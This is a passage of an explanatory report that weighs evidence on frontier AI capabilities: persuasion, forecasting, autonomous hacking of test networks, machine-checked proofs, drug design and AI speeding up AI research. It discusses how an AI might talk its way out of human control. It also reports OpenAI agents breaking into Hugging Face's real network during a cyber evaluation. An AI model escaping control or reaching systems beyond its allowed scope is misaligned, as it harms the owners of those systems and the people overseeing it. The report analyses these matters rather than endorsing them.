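These results are evidence against the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings much greater influence. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that knows someone well, because these models had only a person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, a few demographic and political details.

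### AI against debate champions

A later preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the human debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best. The people whom the debaters and AIs tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

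All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows the average shift in opinion compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
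|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

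The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point could be due to chance. The lead in the last row comes from a comparison within one experiment. Measured the same way, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before the coaching. A few of the 275 human persuaders scored above the AI average, but by no more than luck would produce.

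AI led because it wrote more and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and started to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In persuasion, then, AI's advantage is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence.

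Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when a partner had told them many falsehoods.

The set-up may have put people at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send far more facts per minute. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of simple tool in mind, and the restricted AI's results suggest it could close much of the gap.

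The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

AI was therefore more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the difference of about 15p is more reliable.

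In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

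### From a changed opinion to control

These experiments show that AI can beat skilled people at a real form of persuasion, but they provide little evidence about whether it can control anyone. Even right after talking to AI, only 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Nobody had much to lose by changing their mind. The donations cost people at most a pound that the researchers had just given them, and went to a well-known charity. Few people would call that acting against their own self-interest, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion remains untested.

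Bostrom's projection involves much harder cases, such as an AI that talks its way out of human control. The person it has to persuade might know that it is a machine and have instructions to refuse. Average effects also matter less here, because an AI that wanted access to a computer would need only one person to agree, and it could try thousands of people or talk to the same person every day for a year. The experiments mostly tested single conversations between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them.

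People can also refuse to talk. The participants in these studies had signed up for paid surveys, and most real audiences would give a stranger much less than 14 minutes. A superintelligence could perhaps get people to talk to it by being useful, since hundreds of millions already choose to talk to chatbots every week.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is easier to measure than persuasion because the world eventually supplies the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning an election:

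- if she wins, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if she loses, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Now suppose that 80% is exactly right, so that candidates in this position win four times out of five:

- average score = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Nobody with the same information could average better than 0.16, and this is the kind of unavoidable error that Narayanan and Kapoor mean. But the unavoidable error depends on what the forecaster knows. A campaign with excellent private polls might correctly put the chance at 95%, which would give it an average score of about 0.05. A superintelligence could therefore gain a lot by finding information that others had missed, although chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict some events.

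### AI and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with human superforecasters. It asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The test has two types of question, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Software generates "dataset" questions from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, while "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on future events.

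In 2025 superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, about as much as models improved in a year. The institute's post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Market questions seemed to be the harder half. In April 2026 superforecasters scored roughly 0.039 on them and the best AI 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). A forecaster would get about the same scores by always giving the right answer a probability of 80%, for the superforecasters' score, or 76%, for the AI's. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

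By July 2026 the gap had apparently closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also one of the first systems to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These probabilities are too high to show a clear difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out.

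Another weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the newest models answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI keeps improving while the human score stays fixed. Superforecasters can now use AI themselves, and might do better than they did in 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

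A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that if enough systems take part, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results in July. But such leads can be temporary, as three of the four DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on the dataset leaderboard in March had fallen below them by April.

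Market questions have another problem, because a model can look up other people's forecasts. If a betting market puts an event at 70%, a model that repeats 70% will score as well as the market without any insight of its own. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, tested whether models have such insight. It found that leading models added almost nothing to market prices between 2024 and 2026, while superforecasters had added much more in the one round for which their forecasts are public. If this holds up, matching superforecasters' scores doesn't show that AI can match their judgement.

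### The Metaculus Cup

In a forecasting tournament, people and AI can answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the very best people were slightly ahead and would lose that lead in about six months.

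On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. One system had already finished third in the spring cup. Finishing positions don't show how much better the winner was, and the results of a single season depend a good deal on luck.

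*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. The people in the September cup were competing for a share of $5,000, which is little pay for months of following the news. Preseen's system can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For one question, it read election results that Ethiopia's election board had published in Amharic. As with persuasion, much of AI's advantage seems to come from handling more information. The author thinks people still have better judgement, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed.

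Making a profit from betting is a harder test of forecasting than getting a good score, because a trader makes money only by knowing something the market price doesn't already reflect. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, while another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on $100,000 over about three months. The first result is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but with so many traders, a few will do very well by luck. FutureSearch's gain may be more typical of what these systems can do.

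Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. AI has probably caught up with the best individual forecasters, which is evidence against their prediction but doesn't refute it. A proper test would compare AI with teams of superforecasters using their own software, on questions about politics. If AI's scores soon stop improving at about the level of those teams, that will support the view that people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

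### Forecasts that a strategist needs

Good forecasts are only part of what Bostrom called strategizing. A strategist also has to know what would happen under each of several plans, including plans that nobody will carry out. This means answering conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later post on Alexander's blog, reports that AI did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025. Experts consulted for the post thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

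Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose opposition parties tend to win elections when the economy is already weakening. A forecaster could then rightly say that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins. But the opposition's victory would not cause the recession, so it would be a mistake to vote against it on the basis of this forecast.

Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different plan. Randomised experiments can answer some of these questions, but not who would win an election or a war. An AI could therefore score very well on ForecastBench and still be a poor strategist. Nobody has yet measured how well AI plans against opponents who are also planning.

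### Breaking into networks

Hacking has a clearer test than strategy. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower.

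These networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. In July AISI still described its ranges as lacking defenders, while newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost completed The Last Ones on average, as The Decoder reported.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The builders of earlier ranges had planted weaknesses for a model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route. AISI wanted to see whether models could discover one themselves, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra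 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every run they completed. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Defences | Model and date of report (2026) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | No active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
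| The Last Ones | No active defenders | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | No active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Automatic protection, but nobody responding to alerts | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
| Zero Energy | Automatic protection, but nobody responding to alerts | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Automatic protection, but nobody responding to alerts | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

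GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed nearly 43 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is better evidence of general problem-solving than following a planted trail would be.

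Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company network in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and one of Windows' security features didn't work in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they started without any passwords.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

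During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The ranges show that AI can already do, on its own, much of the technical work behind the escapes and thefts that Bostrom projected. But they don't compare AI with the best human hackers, who also break into well-protected networks. They also leave out defenders with equally good AI, against whom hacking would not count as a superpower. A defender with the same model could find and repair weaknesses in its own network first. Whether the attacker or the defender would benefit more probably depends on how quickly organisations make repairs, and Haigh advised fixing weaknesses within hours instead of days.

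## Machine discoveries in mathematics and natural science

A discovery can show that a machine has gone beyond what people already knew, which a test with an answer key cannot do. But reports of discoveries usually leave out the failed attempts. Like a medical case report about one patient who recovered after taking a drug, they show that success is possible but not how often it happens.

### How often AI solves open problems

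Most of the striking cases in 2026 came from mathematics. In May an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In August OpenAI announced ten more results from its GPT-6 Astra model, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

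OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many there were, how much human guidance the model received or what the failures cost. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president wrongly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that people had already published.

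*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Epoch AI published in September, describes a test that records failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access, and a solution counted only if it came with a valid Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

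Epoch then let GPT-6 Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Including failed attempts, these successes cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The model solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so a bigger budget per attempt probably helped more than repeated attempts.

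Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, two months after Bloom's list appeared, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Solvers outside Epoch did not have to keep to its budget, and it is again unknown which problems OpenAI tried and failed to solve.

Requiring a Lean proof also makes Epoch's test harder than the mathematics alone. The written proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a solution but run out of money before writing it up in Lean.

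### What a Lean proof guarantees

A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by basic rules of logic. The check is the same whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or from a model that made many wrong attempts first. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

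The mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement match the original problem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. The tool Comparator, for instance, starts from a trusted copy of the statement and accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement and adds no assumptions. This stops an author from quietly changing a definition or assuming the conclusion.

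Answering the first question takes a person who understands the problem. Lean's conventions can mislead a translator. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and any number divided by zero is 0. A careless translation can turn a hard problem into a much easier one. Even when the translation is right, mathematicians have to judge whether the result matters and work out why it is true.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that when an AI writes a proof in English and then translates it into Lean, the Lean version may follow a different argument, so checking it may give no reason to trust the English one. A correct Lean proof of the right statement still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who reads the English version to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a broken argument.

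### The fluid equations

Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's best-known result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that a blow-up can occur when an outside force pushes the fluid. The official problem allows such a force if it is smooth. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

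People were close to this result too. On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted proofs that related fluid equations can blow up under a smooth force. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that they had built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa (Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*). OpenAI's result is therefore better evidence that AI can solve frontier problems in mathematics before people do than that it can solve problems people couldn't.

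On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, obtained with heavy use of AI, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force. They first used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and then argued that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls the general strategy clear but says the paper needs more work. Shortly after the announcement, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the authors had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

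Meanwhile, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them, while Torres reports that Quanta Magazine counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that many of the results had not yet gone through the tests for his last two questions. Even if many turn out to be wrong or trivial, a batch like this is hard to dismiss as one lucky case. It does not, however, include a list of the problems on which the model failed.

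### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day in November, Alpöge claimed in a four-page note on his website that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number, and the Riemann zeta function determines how far the estimate can be off. The function takes complex numbers, which are points on a plane, and equals zero at infinitely many of them. Some of these zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line, where the real part is ½.

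If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate is never much larger than the square root of the number. For x of at least 2,657:

error < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

- For x = 1,000,000, the limit is 1,000 × 13.8 ÷ 25.1 = about 550.
- The formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498, so the actual error is about 130.

Mathematicians have checked trillions of zeros of the Riemann zeta function by computer and found every one on the critical line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But no number of examples can rule out an exception among the zeros not yet checked.

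Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, which settles an analogous question in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a possible substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, suggesting a length of √X to study primes up to X. Alpöge wrote in the announcement that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

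Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written version. The next day, the Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and proof were correct. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept a wrong proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

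The hypothesis is unlikely to have been mistranslated, because the theorem matches the formal statement already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to their argument. The verified code also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions mathematicians have proposed.

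Anthropic had a commercial interest in the announcement, which came the day after its shares began trading. But a Lean proof doesn't require anyone to trust its author. The evidence that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved is about as strong as mathematical evidence gets without human understanding. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

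Mathematicians may understand the proof sooner than the first reports suggested. According to thezvi, Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which makes it much shorter than the Lean proof of the unit distance result. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some leading mathematicians had begun to follow the argument.

### How much the proof shows

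Tao had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis together by 2050. Although the problem had resisted mathematicians for 167 years, proving it would not necessarily meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, even in one field. That definition sets the bar at a decade's work by a huge, well-coordinated group of experts, and nobody had organised such an effort to prove the hypothesis. Many experts spent little time on it because they saw no clear way to begin, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

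Claude also didn't do it alone. Alpöge chose the approach and worked with the model for months, and few people were better qualified to do so. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle the hypothesis when asked, though the attempt produced a new partial result about the zeros. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, but a better model may also explain it, and he didn't say which version of Claude he used.

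Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion, writing that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI itself. That is plausible for work that can be checked quickly and reliably. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A model can try a million proofs and use Lean to reject the invalid ones, but it can't test a couple's wedding plans by holding the wedding repeatedly.

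Physics falls between mathematics and the other natural sciences, because its theories are mathematical but experiments have to decide which are right. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

### A disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, which makes it harder to judge what a machine has contributed, as a dispute in September 2026 shows. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

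Experiments can show whether an enzyme works, but not who had the idea. Determining that would require a complete record of what Claude had seen, including its training data and what users told it. Claude may have added something important, but until outsiders can separate its contribution from the Copenhagen group's, the case is weak evidence that AI can make biological discoveries by itself.

### Drugs designed with AI

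AI-designed drugs offer better evidence, because they have to go through the same clinical trials as other drugs. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small number of people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a large group.

The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In 2025 it published the results of a phase 2a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. A larger and longer trial is needed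 to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 by the end of 2023, well above the usual rate for the industry. In phase 2 the figure was about 40%, which is roughly normal, though few of the drugs had got that far. AI seems to have helped chemists design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. It had not yet clearly helped them choose the right biological target, and many drugs fail because the target is wrong.

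### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI could help people with little laboratory experience carry out biology experiments. About half of the 153 participants could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Both groups worked for several weeks on a series of standard virology tasks.

Only four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even this could be due to chance.

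The result suggests that advice from the models of 2025 couldn't turn novices into competent technicians. It is poor evidence about newer models, and worse evidence about a superintelligence that could watch a beginner's hands through a camera or run robots itself. But it does show why scores on written biology questions can be misleading, because the participants needed more than correct instructions to succeed in the lab.

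### Testing the compressed century

Amodei's projection of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years depends heavily on how long experiments take. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which six are clinical trials, and AI makes everything except the trials a hundred times faster:

- 4 years of other work ÷ 100 = 0.04 years
- 6 + 0.04 = 6.04 years in total
- 10 ÷ 6.04 = about 1.7 times as fast

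Infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on this, since the trials would still take six years. To make the whole process ten times faster, the trials would have to finish in 0.96 years, about a sixth of the time they take now.

Amodei's reply is that AI would shorten the trials too. He argues that trials take so long largely because most drugs work only slightly, and it takes many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is:

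n = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's benefit divided by the typical variation between patients. Each group needs 400 patients if d is 0.2, but only 25 if the drug is four times as effective.

There are precedents for fast drug development. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, restored normal blood counts in 53 of the first 54 patients who received an adequate dose, and American regulators approved it less than three years after the first patient took it. Companies developed COVID vaccines faster by overlapping the trial phases and starting manufacturing before they had the results. Better trial methods can also speed up the testing of old drugs. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial compared several COVID treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, and within about three months it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

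But COVID was an unusually favourable case. Infections were common, patients recovered or died within weeks, and governments paid for almost everything. Moderna designed a very effective vaccine in two days once the virus's genetic sequence was public, but even in an emergency, the company needed about 11 months of testing and manufacturing to get it authorised in the United States.

Trials are harder to shorten when a disease progresses slowly. A more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients, but if the disease takes five years to get worse, doctors may still have to wait years to see whether the drug prevents that. Researchers can measure an early sign instead, such as a protein in the blood, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they assumed this would save lives. In a large trial, patients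 on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

Running more trials at once would increase the number of new drugs, but it wouldn't make the first one arrive sooner. If trials still took six years, a decade of AI-driven medicine could deliver only the treatments designed in its first four years. Amodei could be right about cancers in which a good drug shrinks tumours within weeks. His prediction that people will live to 150 is much harder to confirm in ten years, because someone who is 80 now will be only 90 by then.

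## How AI performs in real work and speeds up AI research

Most AI research experiments run on computers and don't require waits like a six-year clinical trial, so AI research should be one of the first fields where better AI speeds up overall progress. Good's intelligence explosion would also have to begin there. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let outside investigators study its internal records in 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of its own AI. Much of their evidence is secret, and independent tests of AI in real work have mostly found smaller effects.

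### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about their risks. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would soon stop it. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

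The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers held about 15 interviews with staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data they studied: benchmark scores, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, headcount, training compute, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

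The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. These models matter because a company's best models are the most likely to be speeding up its research, and outsiders normally can't see them.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

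### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

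The confidence interval doesn't cover every way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says most were near two. The low result is therefore unusual, but a reasonable analyst could find almost no acceleration in the same scores.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept its old pace.

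The philosopher Toby Ord similarly objected that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company can increase its computing power at a steady average rate and still use it in occasional large runs.

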